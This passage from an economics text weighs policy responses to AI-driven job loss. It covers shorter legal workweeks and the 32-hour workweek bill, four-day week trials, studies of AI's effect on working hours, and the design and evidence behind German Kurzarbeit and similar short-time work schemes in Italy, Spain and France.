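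The results also come mostly from modest cuts. A 2% reduction in actual hours is less than one hour in a 40-hour week. Many of the historical laws applied to weeks far longer than today's, and tired workers have more to gain from rest. The economist John Hicks made this argument in 1932 about early factories, where employers had kept people working past the point at which longer hours added to output. A cut from 40 hours to 32 might not have the same effect as a cut from 60 to 54.

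### Leisure without vacancies

If output really did hold up after these reforms, the effect on employment depends on whether more people worked or each hour of work produced more. A country's output is its number of workers times the average hours each one works times output per hour. If output rises by 2.9% and the average week falls by 2%, the number of workers and output per hour must together have risen by about 5%. Shorter weeks would be an excellent way to absorb displaced people if that 5% was all extra workers, but they would create no jobs if it was all output per hour.

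The two headline figures don't show whether shorter working weeks created jobs, but the country studies count jobs, and most find no gain. Higher output per hour therefore probably made up for most of the lost hours. In France, value added per hour rose by about 5% in the firms that had to shorten their week, and tax cuts were needed just to keep the number of jobs from falling.

Employers can raise output per hour by cutting idle time, reorganizing shifts, asking people to work faster or buying machines. When American coal mines moved from ten-hour days to eight at the turn of the 20th century, output at first fell almost in proportion to hours, but better technology made up the loss fairly quickly.

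Workers still gain free time, usually for the same weekly pay, and sometimes better health. In Sweden, a 1920 law cut the week from 55 hours to 48 for only some occupations. Prodromidis, Karlsson and Kühnle (2025), in *Working Hours and Workers’ Health*, found that mortality among the workers with shorter hours fell by around 15% over the next six years. A country could reasonably shorten its working week for that reason alone.

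These gains go to people who have jobs. Someone who has lost a job to a machine benefits only if an employer needs another worker, and an office that can do 40 hours of work in 36 does not. Higher output may eventually create work elsewhere by raising incomes and spending, as any productivity gain can, but that route is slower and less certain than the one Black had in mind in 1933.

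## The four-day week as a response to AI

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced a bill to shorten the standard American workweek to 32 hours, close to the 30 that Hugo Black wanted in 1932. According to Takano's office, in *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026), Takano first introduced the bill in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The sponsors now present it as a way for workers to share in the gains from AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has proposed trials of a 32-hour week.

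### The bill and the OpenAI proposal

The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act would amend the 1938 law that set the overtime threshold. According to a *Fortune* article (Sataua, 2026), the threshold would begin to fall at least six months after enactment and reach 32 hours after four years. Employers could still schedule 40 hours, but they would owe overtime for hours above the threshold and could not cut weekly pay or benefits because of the change. The bill would also require overtime pay after eight hours in one day and double pay after twelve, which would make four ten-hour days expensive.

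The bill covers only "nonexempt" employees, meaning those entitled to overtime under US law. Most of them are paid by the hour, while many managers and professionals are exempt.

Its effect would depend on which hourly wage the overtime premium applies to. A worker on $20 an hour earns $800 for 40 hours. If that $800 becomes the pay for 32 hours, the hourly wage rises to $25, and a 40-hour week costs the employer $1,100. If the hourly wage stays at $20, a 40-hour week costs $880. A 32-hour week would still cost $800, so the employer would get the last eight hours for $80 and have little reason to shorten the week.

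In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas that the company describes as "intentionally early and exploratory." One of them, listed in the summary *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, is an "efficiency dividend" that would turn gains from AI into better benefits, higher pay or fewer hours. To reduce hours, according to the text quoted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, OpenAI proposes that governments encourage employers and unions to run time-limited pilots of a 32-hour week that involve no loss in pay and "hold output and service levels constant." Employers would then turn the hours saved into a permanently shorter week, paid time off that workers can bank, or both.

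### Why constant output creates no vacancies

The 100-person firm from the earlier examples works 40-hour weeks. To produce the same amount in 32-hour weeks without hiring, it needs 25% more output per hour, since 32 × 1.25 = 40. Suppose AI supplies that gain and everyone earns $800 a week.

| What the firm does | Workers | Hours each | Output | Weekly wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (before AI) | 100 | 40 | 100 | $80,000 |
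| Dismisses staff it no longer needs | 80 | 40 | 100 | $64,000 |
| Shortens the week at full pay | 100 | 32 | 100 | $80,000 |
| Keeps the 40-hour week and sells more | 100 | 40 | 125 | $80,000 |

The shorter week protects 20 jobs that the firm might otherwise have cut, and the staff take the whole gain as time off. But the firm has no reason to hire, because the same 100 people still make everything it sells. If output per hour rose by only 10%, the firm would need about 14 more people to keep output steady, and its wage bill would rise by 14%. An employer would then probably go back to five days.

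### Where the 35 million comes from

The best-known estimate of how many people could move to a 32-hour week comes from Juliet Schor, a Boston College sociologist who leads the research on four-day-week trials. In a 2026 paper for the Political Economy Research Institute, she estimated that AI could let 35 million US workers, 28% of the workforce, make that move within a decade, according to Sataua.

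Three years earlier, Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2023) had published the same two figures in a report for Autonomy, a British research institute, so Schor's estimate probably comes from there. They started from existing analyses of how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could affect work, and estimated how many people could become productive enough by 2033 to work 20% fewer hours for the same pay. For a 10% cut in hours, their estimate rises to 128 million workers, or 71%.

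The calculation appears to assume that a 20% gain in productivity allows a 20% cut in hours. Garcia and colleagues make that assumption explicit in a companion study of Britain. But a worker who produces 20% more per hour needs 33 hours and 20 minutes to do what used to take 40 hours. Unless the researchers meant that AI cuts the time a task takes by 20%, some of the 35 million would still need more than 32 hours a week to do their current work.

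The percentages also imply different workforce sizes, because 35 million is 28% of 125 million, while 128 million is 71% of about 180 million. Thirty-five million would be about 21% of the 163.6 million Americans at work in October 2026.

If between 21% and 28% of workers produced 25% more per hour, average productivity would rise by roughly 5% to 7%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's 2025 forecast, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, puts the gain from AI at only 1.5% by 2035. That may well be too low, given how fast AI has improved since. The 35 million figure also predates today's much stronger models, so the number of jobs with a large enough gain could be higher. But the figure rests on the assumption that employers turn the whole gain into time off, and the size of the gain has no bearing on whether they would.

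### What the company trials found

Some firms have already fitted five days' work into four, mostly without relying on AI. Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries for *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being*. Each organization reorganized its work, then ran a six-month trial at full pay. Employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health, while staff at 12 comparison companies showed no such pattern.

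Balint-Kurti reports from a Harvard panel that 182 of the 203 companies in Schor's data chose to continue the four-day week after their trial, and that 177 are still on it. By 2026, more than 400 companies and about 13,000 employees in 15 countries had taken part, and about 90% of the organizations had kept the shorter week, according to *Juliet Schor*, a Harvard sociology department notice for a talk.

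These firms all volunteered, and they differ from most of the economy. In *The Four-Day Workweek*, Schor writes that 60% had 25 or fewer employees, most staff were salaried and only a quarter lacked a college degree. Many offices recovered the lost day by cutting meetings and protecting time for uninterrupted work. Other employers, such as charities and restaurants with exhausted staff, simply gave people the day off and benefited because fewer quit.

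The trial also relied on self-reporting. Employees rated their health and stress, knowing that a good result might let them keep the free day, and companies judged their own performance. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a 2026 review, reports that the 2022 British trial involved about 2,900 people, of whom 1,967 answered the first survey and 1,682 the last. The finding that people felt better with an extra day off is credible. The claim that output held up is weaker, because a design office, for example, has no simple count of what it produces. Schor found a small, inconsistent increase in the pace of work, which suggests that some of the gain came from extra effort.

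Iceland's trials covered a much wider range of jobs, including some in schools and hospitals. According to the same review, about 2,500 public employees there cut their week from 40 hours to 35 or 36, only about half the cut that a 32-hour week requires. Their stress fell, and their health and family life improved, according to the review.

Schor's argument is harder to apply to blue-collar work. The economist Meeropol (2026) finds it convincing, but notes that a skeptic could point to assembly lines, which might need extra workers to keep moving on a four-day week, each with their own benefit costs. So a four-day week is most likely to create jobs in factories, where it would also cost employers the most. Schor agrees that manufacturers have less room to shorten hours at no cost, because global competition has already forced them to cut much of their wasted time.

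Outside the trials, the four-day week has spread slowly. More than 2.7 million British workers, almost 11% of the workforce, report working one, according to the World Economic Forum (2025), but momentum slowed after the pilots of 2022 and 2023. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*, a 2026 trial protocol, distinguishes four-day weeks that cut hours from "compressed" schedules that fit the same hours into fewer days. In the United States, Schor finds that four ten-hour days and alternate Fridays off are spreading faster than the 32-hour week.

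### Whether AI shortens working time

AI can shorten the working week only if it saves people time and they then work less instead of doing other tasks. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested both conditions in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, a little over an hour in Denmark's standard 37-hour week. But their recorded hours and earnings did not change, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%.

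The surveys ended in 2024, when the tools were far weaker, so the 3% figure is out of date. The finding that hours did not change may last longer, because employment contracts set hours and better chatbots do not change those contracts.

In American data, exposure to AI is associated with longer working hours. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a government survey in which people record everything they did the day before. It scores each occupation's AI exposure by how many of its tasks current AI could perform or speed up, as estimated from the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, a rise in exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with an extra 3.75 hours of work a week. Over the whole period from 2004 to 2023, the gap was 2.25 hours.

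Jiang and colleagues give several reasons why a tool that saves time might lengthen the day:

- An hour of work with AI can produce more and pay more, so people choose to work more hours.
- Software makes it easier for employers to monitor effort. During the 2020 shift to remote work, hours rose more in jobs that were more exposed to AI monitoring.
- Workers with little bargaining power don't receive enough of the gain to afford more leisure. Hours grew most where a few employers dominated local hiring, or where strong competition passed the gains on to customers.

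The 3.75-hour figure is probably too high as an estimate of ChatGPT's effect. The data include only one full year after its release, when many people in exposed jobs had barely started using it, and hours were still adjusting after the pandemic. The exposure score also measures what AI could do in a job, whether or not anyone there used it. The Danish and American results can still both be right, because official hours records can miss unpaid evening work that a diary would include.

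*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, examines 321 occupations using data on what people do with Anthropic's AI models. It found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the most exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. Weaker demand for office workers after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 could also explain the wage data.

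So far there is little sign that AI shortens the working week by itself. This weakens forecasts that employers will offer a four-day week on their own, but it is also the strongest argument for shortening the week by law.

### The argument over a law

Schor (2025) told a Senate committee that most companies can introduce AI without consulting workers or sharing the gains, and asked why employers would keep people "whose work is disappearing." In the example above, the firm that shortens its week has a wage bill 25% higher than a rival that dismisses 20 people and sells the same amount. Even a generous employer might not survive long with the higher wage bill. A law that applied to both firms would remove the rival's advantage, but not a foreign competitor's.

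Schor also calculates that the United States used less than 8% of its productivity growth between 1973 and 2019 to shorten hours, while Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and France used 25% to 38%. Part of the fall in European hours came from the spread of part-time jobs, but the contrast suggests that technology alone does not determine how a country divides its productivity gains.

Takano's office adds that productivity has risen by 93.2% since 1979 and wages by 33.7%. On those figures, hourly pay would have to rise by about 45% to catch up with productivity, so the 25% rise that comes with a 32-hour week at full pay looks affordable. But the gap is a national average, and a restaurant whose productivity has barely changed has no past gains to pay for the raise.

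Opponents can argue that a four-day week would cost employers too much. Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, quotes Mark Dixon, the head of the office-space company IWG, who expects new tasks to fill any time that AI frees. He thinks businesses can't afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours and can't pass the cost on to customers. Under the bill's four-year schedule, output per hour would have to rise by about 5.7% a year to keep labor costs per unit from rising. The growth that Takano's office cites is about 1.4% a year, and at that pace a 25% gain would take about 16 years, with no other pay raises in the meantime. AI might speed this up, but the bill would lower the overtime threshold either way. Past cuts in the legal week mostly created no jobs, and a higher hourly wage gives employers another reason to automate.

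The bill also fits AI's effects poorly. In the Penn Wharton forecast, workers around the 80th percentile of earnings are the most exposed, with about half of their work open to automation, and the lowest earners are the least exposed. Many of the exposed professionals are exempt from overtime, so the bill would not affect their hours. It would cover cooks and warehouse staff, whose employers have less to gain from AI and would have to pay for the shorter week in some other way.

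Unions can instead negotiate shorter hours where the gains exist. Labor Notes' *Labor's Answer to A.I.?* describes a contract at the fundraising website Kickstarter, whose staff went on strike to defend their four-day week. The contract grants a 32-hour week at full pay on the premise of "still achieving 100 percent productivity," almost the same condition as in OpenAI's pilots. But few American office workers belong to a union, and the rest would have to rely on their employer's goodwill.

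## Kurzarbeit and other short-time work schemes

Short-time work also shortens the week, but only until demand recovers. In a four-day week at full pay, the employer covers wages for the hours not worked, whereas under short-time work public insurance covers most of those wages and the worker loses the rest.

### From potash miners to the pandemic

The German scheme is the oldest. In 1910 a law limited how much potash, a mineral used in fertilizer, each German mine could sell, and provided compensation for miners who lost shifts as a result. During the 1920s the government supported short-time workers in other industries, and the 1927 law that created national unemployment insurance made this support part of it. Contributions from employers and workers still fund the support.

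West German firms used the scheme in every later downturn. In 1975, after the first oil crisis, about 770,000 people were on short time in an average month. Kurzarbeit became famous abroad in 2009, when German output fell by more than 5% and unemployment hardly rose. Up to 1.4 million people were on short time that spring. Firms also canceled overtime and let staff use up hours they had saved in earlier years, so Kurzarbeit explains only part of the result.

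Far more people went on short time during the pandemic, including almost 6 million Germans in April 2020. Giupponi and Landais (2022), in *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions*, put the share of employees on such schemes that month at 15% in Germany, 31% in Italy and 35% in France. In the United States, 26 states had short-time work programs in operation in 2020, but hardly any firms used them, and the country relied mostly on unemployment insurance instead.

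Part of the gap between American and European unemployment in 2020 came from how governments count workers who are sent home temporarily. The US rate reached 14.8% in April, and more than three-quarters of the unemployed were on temporary layoff, expecting to go back. A German waiter on Kurzarbeit with zero hours was in much the same position but counted as employed.

### How a firm uses Kurzarbeit

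Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Time Work Extensions*, set out the German procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The firm agrees the cut in hours with its works council, the body that employees elect to represent them. German law gives the council a say in the decision, so management can't impose short time alone. A firm without a council generally needs the workers' own consent.
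2. The firm notifies the employment agency. It has to show that the loss of work is temporary and comes from economic causes or an unavoidable event, and that it has already tried milder measures, such as running down saved hours.
3. At least one-third of the employees must each lose at least 10% of their hours. During the pandemic the government lowered the one-third to one-tenth.
4. Every month, the firm decides how many hours each person works. It pays wages for those hours and a benefit for the others, normally 60% of the lost net pay, or 67% for employees with children.
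5. The firm sends the agency a list of the workers and their lost hours, and the agency reimburses the benefit.
6. When the short-time period ends, the agency examines the whole claim. All payments are provisional until then.

Suppose a worker earns €4,000 a month gross and takes home about €2,600. The firm halves her hours. Her gross wage falls to €2,000, but she still takes home about €1,500, because income tax falls faster than pay. The benefit replaces 60% of the roughly €1,100 she has lost in take-home pay.

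| Monthly amounts | Full hours | Half hours, no benefit | Half hours with Kurzarbeit | The same, with a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home wage | €2,600 | €1,500 | €1,500 | €1,500 |
| Short-time benefit | – | – | €660 | €737 |
| Total | €2,600 | €1,500 | €2,160 | €2,237 |
| Share of usual income | 100% | 58% | 83% | 86% |

Under Kurzarbeit, a German worker who normally takes home €2,600 a month keeps 83% of that income when her hours are halved. If her hours fell to zero, she would receive €1,560, or 60%, which is hard to live on for long. In 2020 the government therefore raised the rate for people who had lost at least half their work, to 70% from the fourth month and 80% from the seventh. Some collective agreements also require employers to top up the benefit.

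The firm normally owes social insurance contributions on 80% of the lost gross pay, including the share the worker would usually pay. In the example, that is roughly €600 a month for a worker whose hours are cut in half. In 2009 and 2020 the government covered some or all of these contributions, which made it much cheaper for firms to keep workers.

The law limits how long a firm can draw the benefit. The cabinet can raise the limit by regulation when the labor market is in unusual trouble, and it has often done so.

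| When | Longest period of benefit |
|---|---|
| Standard limit until the end of 2015 | 6 months |
| Decision of November 2008 | 18 months |
| Decision of May 2009 | 24 months |
| Decision of December 2009 | 18 months |
| Decisions of December 2010 and December 2012 | 12 months |
| Standard limit since 2016 | 12 months |
| Pandemic, at its longest | 28 months |
| December 2024 to December 2026 | 24 months |

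### Whether it saves jobs in a slump

For a long time, economists could say little about whether short-time work saved jobs. Firms that apply are in trouble, so they lose more jobs than other firms with or without the scheme. Most countries also admit nearly every firm, which leaves no comparison group.

Italy is an exception because its eligibility rules happen to treat similar firms differently. Its scheme for firms in crisis, the *Cassa Integrazione Guadagni Straordinaria*, replaces about 80% of lost earnings up to a cap. In the 1970s, social security officials decided which kinds of firm could use it, with codes that split even narrow industries. A firm must also have had more than 15 employees. Giupponi and Landais used both rules to compare eligible firms with nearly identical ineligible ones in the years after 2008.

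The firms on short time cut hours per employee by about 40% and had about 40% more employees than they otherwise would have. For example, a firm that would have shrunk to 100 people working 40 hours a week kept about 140 people working 24 hours. The firms were also more likely to survive, and the gains were mostly among those that had little cash before the crisis. Hourly wages did not change.

Giupponi and Landais also cite two studies with similar results. In Switzerland, Daniel Kopp and Michael Siegenthaler compared firms on short time with firms whose applications officials had rejected, and found that the scheme raised employment during the Great Recession. Both groups had wanted to join, though they may still have differed in unrecorded ways. In France, Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux estimated the effect of short-time work from differences in how quickly local offices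 answered applications and in how close firms were to others that already knew the scheme. They also found large employment gains.

A later version of the French study found that short-time work saved jobs in firms whose revenue had collapsed. Firms with milder losses took the money and cut hours, but they would have kept their staff anyway.

The evidence for short-time work is better than for a shorter legal week because a shorter week with full pay compensation makes each hour of labor more expensive, whereas under short-time work the firm pays only for the hours it uses plus, in Germany, some contributions. The number of hours the firm needs is also close to fixed for a while, as the lump-of-labor assumption requires, and the subsidy lets more people share those hours.

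### When the job does not come back

The Italian gains did not last. The country went into a second recession in 2011, and firms in the bottom quarter for productivity before the crisis had been almost four times as likely to use the scheme as those in the top quarter. The scheme had no long-run effect on employment in the low-productivity firms. Three years later, their short-time workers had the same employment and earnings as workers laid off by similar firms. Short-time workers at the more productive firms did clearly better than their laid-off counterparts.

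Whether a firm saves money by keeping a worker through a shock depends heavily on how long the shock lasts. Suppose a machine builder loses orders, and one of its fitters now costs €2,000 a month more than she brings in. If the firm lets her go, it will have to spend €10,000 to recruit and train someone when orders return. Keeping her saves money if the slump lasts less than five months.

A firm that is short of cash may dismiss a worker even if it expects the slump to last only three months, because it cannot borrow the €6,000 needed to keep her on until then. This is the best argument for a subsidy, since the firm, the worker and the insurance system all gain if she stays.

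Now suppose the subsidy covers €1,500 of the monthly loss. The firm's own cost drops to €500, so it is willing to wait up to 20 months. If another employer would have hired the fitter after six months, the country loses what she would have produced there, even though the firm is acting sensibly. If the job has gone for good, there is no future vacancy and no €10,000 to save, and the subsidy pays her to wait for work that will not return.

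Insuring a job through short-time work makes sense if the job will return. Otherwise, it is better to insure the worker through unemployment benefit and help with finding other work. But nobody knows at the start of a shock whether the job will return, and the firm's managers, who may know most, have the least reason to reveal it.

Keeping workers on short time also holds back other employers. Giupponi and Landais compared more than 600 local labor markets in Italy and found that where more workers were on short time, firms outside the scheme hired less and grew more slowly. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimated that without the scheme, unemployment would have been almost 2 percentage points higher during the recession and productivity about 2% higher. The productivity estimate depends on the model as well as the data.

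### Germany's extension of 2012

The Italian study compares firms with and without access to short-time work. In a crisis, governments usually already have a scheme and only have to decide how long it should last. Brinkmann and colleagues studied that decision using monthly records of every German firm on short time from 2009 to 2021.

About 6% of the firms that used short-time work between 2009 and 2018 used up their full entitlement. Workers left these firms at a faster rate after the benefit ended, but almost all of the extra departures were moves straight to another employer, even in places with high unemployment. This suggests that the benefit had been holding back moves that workers could have made earlier. It isn't proof, because firms that run out of benefit differ from firms that recover early.

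A rule change in Germany provides a stronger test. In early December 2012, worried about the euro crisis, the government doubled the limit on short-time benefits from six months to twelve with almost no warning. Firms that had gone on short time in May had just run out of benefits and could not extend them, while otherwise similar firms that had started in June or soon after got up to six more months that they had not planned for.

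| Effect of the longer limit | Estimate (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with no job, a year on | −0.3 | 1 |
| Workers still at the same firm | +2.8 | 3 |
| Wage growth over four years | up to +5.9 | – |

The main result, in the first row, is that the longer benefit lowered the share of workers without a job by 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error includes a reduction of about 2 points, so the study rules out a large reduction but not a small one. The second row suggests that more people stayed where they were, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

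After four years, a worker on €3,000 a month in a firm with the longer benefit could be earning about €175 a month more than a similar worker in a firm without it. The subsidy seems to have gone largely to workers as higher pay, and Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the extension worked mainly as a wage subsidy.

They explain this with a model in which firms and workers can renegotiate pay. A firm in trouble can keep its staff either by drawing the benefit or by agreeing with them on smaller raises. Workers keep their jobs whether or not the government extends the benefit, but their raises are smaller if it doesn't.

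This is possible in Germany because many firms settle pay with their own staff or depart from industry agreements with union consent. In Italy, national contracts set much of the wage, so firms that can't cut pay have to cut jobs. This would explain why short-time work saved jobs in Italy without changing hourly wages, while six extra months of it in Germany raised wages but saved few jobs or none. The German data also offer some support for this explanation. When the researchers split the firms by industry, region and size, the groups whose wages adjusted most lost the fewest jobs.

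Wage flexibility probably doesn't fully explain why the Italian and German results differ. The Italian study measured the effect of having a scheme at all, during two recessions in a row, while the German study measured the effect of benefits in months seven to twelve, just before a long boom. If most of the German firms no longer needed help by early 2013, a longer benefit had few jobs left to save. So the two studies can both be right, and neither shows what a longer benefit would do in a deep slump in a country with flexible wages.

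The workers who had only six months of support did not do badly, and those who moved to a new employer recovered all the wage growth they had lost.

### The dispute over 24 months

In December 2024 Germany raised the limit on Kurzarbeit from 12 months to 24 for one year, and a year later the government proposed keeping it there until the end of 2026. The sharpest objection came from the federal employment agency's Institute for Employment Research (IAB). Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter (2026), in *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern* ("tackle the transformation instead of extending short-time work"), argue that Germany has a weak cyclical downturn on top of a strong structural one. Wolter also co-wrote the study of the 2012 extension, so the two papers are not independent.

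Fitzenberger and colleagues argue that industry is shrinking for lasting reasons. Output in cars, chemicals, machinery and metalworking has fallen for years. Energy is expensive, Chinese competitors have caught up, and American tariffs weigh on exports. The IAB expected industry to lose 132,000 jobs in 2025 and another 74,000 in 2026. Skilled workers are scarce elsewhere, so many people who lost a job could find another once the economy picked up. Under these conditions, they say, more short-time work risks propping up jobs and business models that can't survive.

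The labor ministry, by contrast, argued in its draft that without the extension, trained employees would become unemployed and firms would have to hire and train new ones once work returned. Fitzenberger and colleagues reply that this assumes the work will return, which is the point in dispute. They concede that nobody can be sure what kind of shock it is until afterwards, and that today's weakness is more serious than the one in 2012, which makes the earlier evidence somewhat less applicable.

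The government's stated aim was to give firms and employees certainty for planning during a weak patch with geopolitical risks. The employment agency, in Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf einer Vierten Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025), called the decision understandable, which put it at odds with its own research institute, though it asked for more use of the time for training. The union federation DGB welcomed the extension because it would keep jobs and know-how in firms. The employers' federation was cooler. According to BDA's *Kurzarbeitergeld löst keine strukturellen Probleme* (2025), short-time pay suits passing slumps but is no cure for structural problems, and it burdens an unemployment insurance fund that has long since used up its reserves. (The benefit cost about €22 billion in 2020 alone.)

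None of this was likely to change the outcome. The trade journalist Pappelbaum reports that the governing parties had settled the matter on November 27, 2025, more than a week before the IAB submitted its comments. The cabinet adopted the regulation on December 17. The official text, *Vierte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), allows Kurzarbeitergeld for up to 24 months, but not beyond December 31, 2026.

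The 12-month limit applies again from January 1, 2027. Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Weisung 202512020 vom 19.12.2025* (2025), an instruction to the agency's offices, states that firms partway through their 24 months get no grace period, and that those that have already drawn 12 months or more lose the benefit. These firms have been short of work longest, so what happens to their staff in 2027 should test the IAB's argument better than the 2012 reform did.

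### Charging the firms that use it most

A time limit is a blunt way to stop firms from keeping jobs that will not return, because it treats a firm in a long slump the same as a firm with no future. Economists often prefer experience rating, where firms that draw more on an insurance scheme pay higher contributions. In American unemployment insurance, for example, an employer who lays off more people pays a higher tax rate in later years.

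Until 2015, Italian firms that used short-time work paid a fee of only 3% to 4.5% of the benefit their workers received. Officials approved 99.99% of applications, firms didn't have to train anyone, and workers didn't have to look for other jobs, so it is not surprising that weak firms used the scheme heavily. A 2015 reform made the fee rise with use. It is now 9% of the pay lost to shorter hours for the first year of use in any five-year period, 12% for the second year and 15% after that.

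German firms already bear a real share of the cost of short-time work through contributions on lost pay, but the rate is the same in the first month as in the twentieth. Fitzenberger and colleagues propose that firms on short time for long periods should pay a larger share. They also suggest that heavy users should repay part of the benefit, or pay higher contributions, once conditions return to normal. These rules could affect firms' behavior only if firms knew about them in advance.

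A charge that falls due during the slump hits firms that are short of cash, whose survival the Italian scheme improved most. A charge that falls due later spares them, but it does little to deter firms that are unlikely to last that long, which are the ones a government most wants to discourage from using the scheme. Making the first few months free or cheap and then raising the firm's share of the cost would partly solve both problems. A firm with a three-month gap in orders would pay almost nothing, while a firm in its second year would have to be confident enough of recovery to pay the higher share.

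### Schemes meant for structural change

Germany has used short-time work to respond to a clearly permanent shock. When East German industry collapsed after reunification, a special rule let firms claim the benefit even for jobs that were not coming back. About 1.6 million East Germans were on short time in an average month of 1991, many of them working no hours at all. A year later the number was under 400,000. The benefit gave people an income and kept them out of the unemployment count for a while, but few of the old jobs survived. It hid unemployment more than it reduced it, although it probably made the first year easier to bear.

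German law now has a separate benefit, the transfer short-time allowance, for workers whose jobs a restructuring will end. They usually leave the firm and join a transfer company, which exists only to counsel, train and place them. The allowance pays the same 60% or 67% as ordinary Kurzarbeit, for up to twelve months. Unlike ordinary Kurzarbeit, it doesn't tie workers to jobs that are disappearing, but both schemes keep workers out of the official unemployment figure. Some employers use the transfer allowance mainly to cut staff without conflict.

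Firms can also keep their workers and move them into different work. Ordinary Kurzarbeit gives workers spare hours in which they could train for this, but they rarely do. In the summer and fall of 2020, only about 5% of short-time workers and 10% of the firms using the scheme used the idle time for training. From 2022 to mid-2024, the government refunded part of the social insurance contributions if staff trained while on short time, but few firms took up the offer.

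The low training numbers are understandable. A firm that expects its orders to return next month can't send workers on a three-month course, and one that expects no recovery has little reason to pay for skills they will use elsewhere. The pandemic also closed many classrooms. Fitzenberger and colleagues suggest making training a condition of the benefit after, for example, six months.

In 2019 the metalworkers' union IG Metall proposed transformation short-time pay, a benefit designed for this problem. Firms facing a lasting change, such as the switch from combustion engines to electric cars, would keep their staff and retrain them during working hours. The employment agency would replace part of the lost pay if the firm and the union had agreed on a plan.

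Germany adopted something close to it in April 2024, the qualification allowance (*Qualifizierungsgeld*). A Bundestag paper describes the allowance as help for firms with a structural need to adapt, so that they can keep employees during training. The rate is again 60% or 67% of lost net pay, so the worker in the earlier example would get the same €2,160 if she spent half her week in class. The firm has to show that structural change will make new skills necessary for at least a fifth of its staff, or a tenth in smaller firms, but it need not be short of orders. It also needs an agreement with the union or works council and generally has to pay for the courses.

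The allowance pays only for training toward a job with the same employer. It suits a carmaker that will need battery technicians, but it doesn't help a firm that will need fewer workers regardless of their skills.

Spain wrote the distinction between temporary and lasting shocks into law in a reform at the end of 2021. Its RED mechanism has two branches, which the government must activate. The cyclical branch is for a general downturn and lasts up to a year. The sectoral branch is for an industry whose workers need retraining and changes of occupation, and firms must offer training to get the discount on employers' contributions. Firms that hire a worker out of the scheme can also get a discount, so the scheme supports moves to new employers as well as keeping workers in their current jobs. Travel agencies were the first industry to use the sectoral branch, in 2022.

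In 2020 France created a long-term version of its scheme, which firms could eventually use over a period of up to four years. Firms needed a collective agreement with commitments on jobs and training. The state also paid most of the cost of courses for workers on short time.

Fitzenberger and colleagues think both countries did better than Germany at combining short-time work with training during the pandemic, but they know of no valid evidence yet on what these rules achieved. Higher enrolment in courses does not by itself show that more people found new jobs.

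In July 2026 the German cabinet approved a bill that would let employees in shrinking industries try out a job at another firm for up to four weeks, or six in exceptional cases, without resigning from their own (Knauth 2026, *Arbeitswelt*). The ministry's invented example is a mechatronics technician at an open-pit coal mine whose job will end within two years. With her boss's agreement, she spends four weeks at a company that builds solar and wind farms, where she and the company find out what she would still have to learn. Sylvia Rietenberg, a Green member of parliament, objected that the bill leaves open how the government will support workers through AI and the shift away from fossil fuels. The measure is small, but it lets workers look for their next job while they still have the old one, which longer short-time benefits give them no reason to do.

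## Longer schooling

Few German firms used the idle hours of short-time work for training. Schools and colleges exist mainly to train people, but they also reduce the time people spend working, which governments have sometimes wanted.

Keeping people in education takes them out of the labor force while they study and changes the skills they bring when they return. Early retirement only takes people out of the labor force, usually permanently.

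About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year. If they all studied full time for one more year, and half of them would otherwise have been in the labor force, it would shrink by roughly 2 million people, or 1.2%. The reduction would last only if every later cohort also stayed the extra year. If a single cohort did so to escape a slump, its members would be looking for work a year later. The actual reduction would be smaller because, as Best points out, many students hold jobs or study part time.

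The later effect of longer schooling depends on what students learn. If machines take over routine work and the remaining jobs need graduates, extra schooling moves people toward those jobs, but otherwise it mostly delays their search for work.

### Child labor and the American high school

The 1933 industry codes that shortened the American working week also barred most employers from hiring children under 16. Reformers had opposed child labor for decades because it harmed children's health and schooling. During the Depression, supporters of a ban also argued that a child's job could go to an unemployed adult. After the Supreme Court struck down the codes, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 brought back a minimum age of 16 for most factory work. From 1935 a new federal agency, the National Youth Administration, paid high-school students up to $6 a month for part-time work so they could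 afford to stay enrolled. It also aimed to keep young people from competing with adults for jobs.

The age limits could open few jobs to adults. The 1930 census counted about 667,000 workers aged 10 to 15, and some 470,000 of them worked on farms, which the codes did not cover. Giving all of the other 200,000 or so jobs to adults would have employed less than 2% of the nearly 13 million people out of work in 1933.

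High-school enrollment grew quickly in the 1930s, but it had been growing almost as quickly for the previous twenty years. The number of students equaled about 15% of the population aged 14 to 17 in 1910, 32% in 1920, 51% in 1930 and 73% in 1940. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz trace the expansion to towns that chose to build and pay for high schools, and to employers who paid more for the skills taught there. They estimate that child-labor and compulsory-schooling laws explain at most 5% or 6% of the rise in enrollment between 1910 and 1939.

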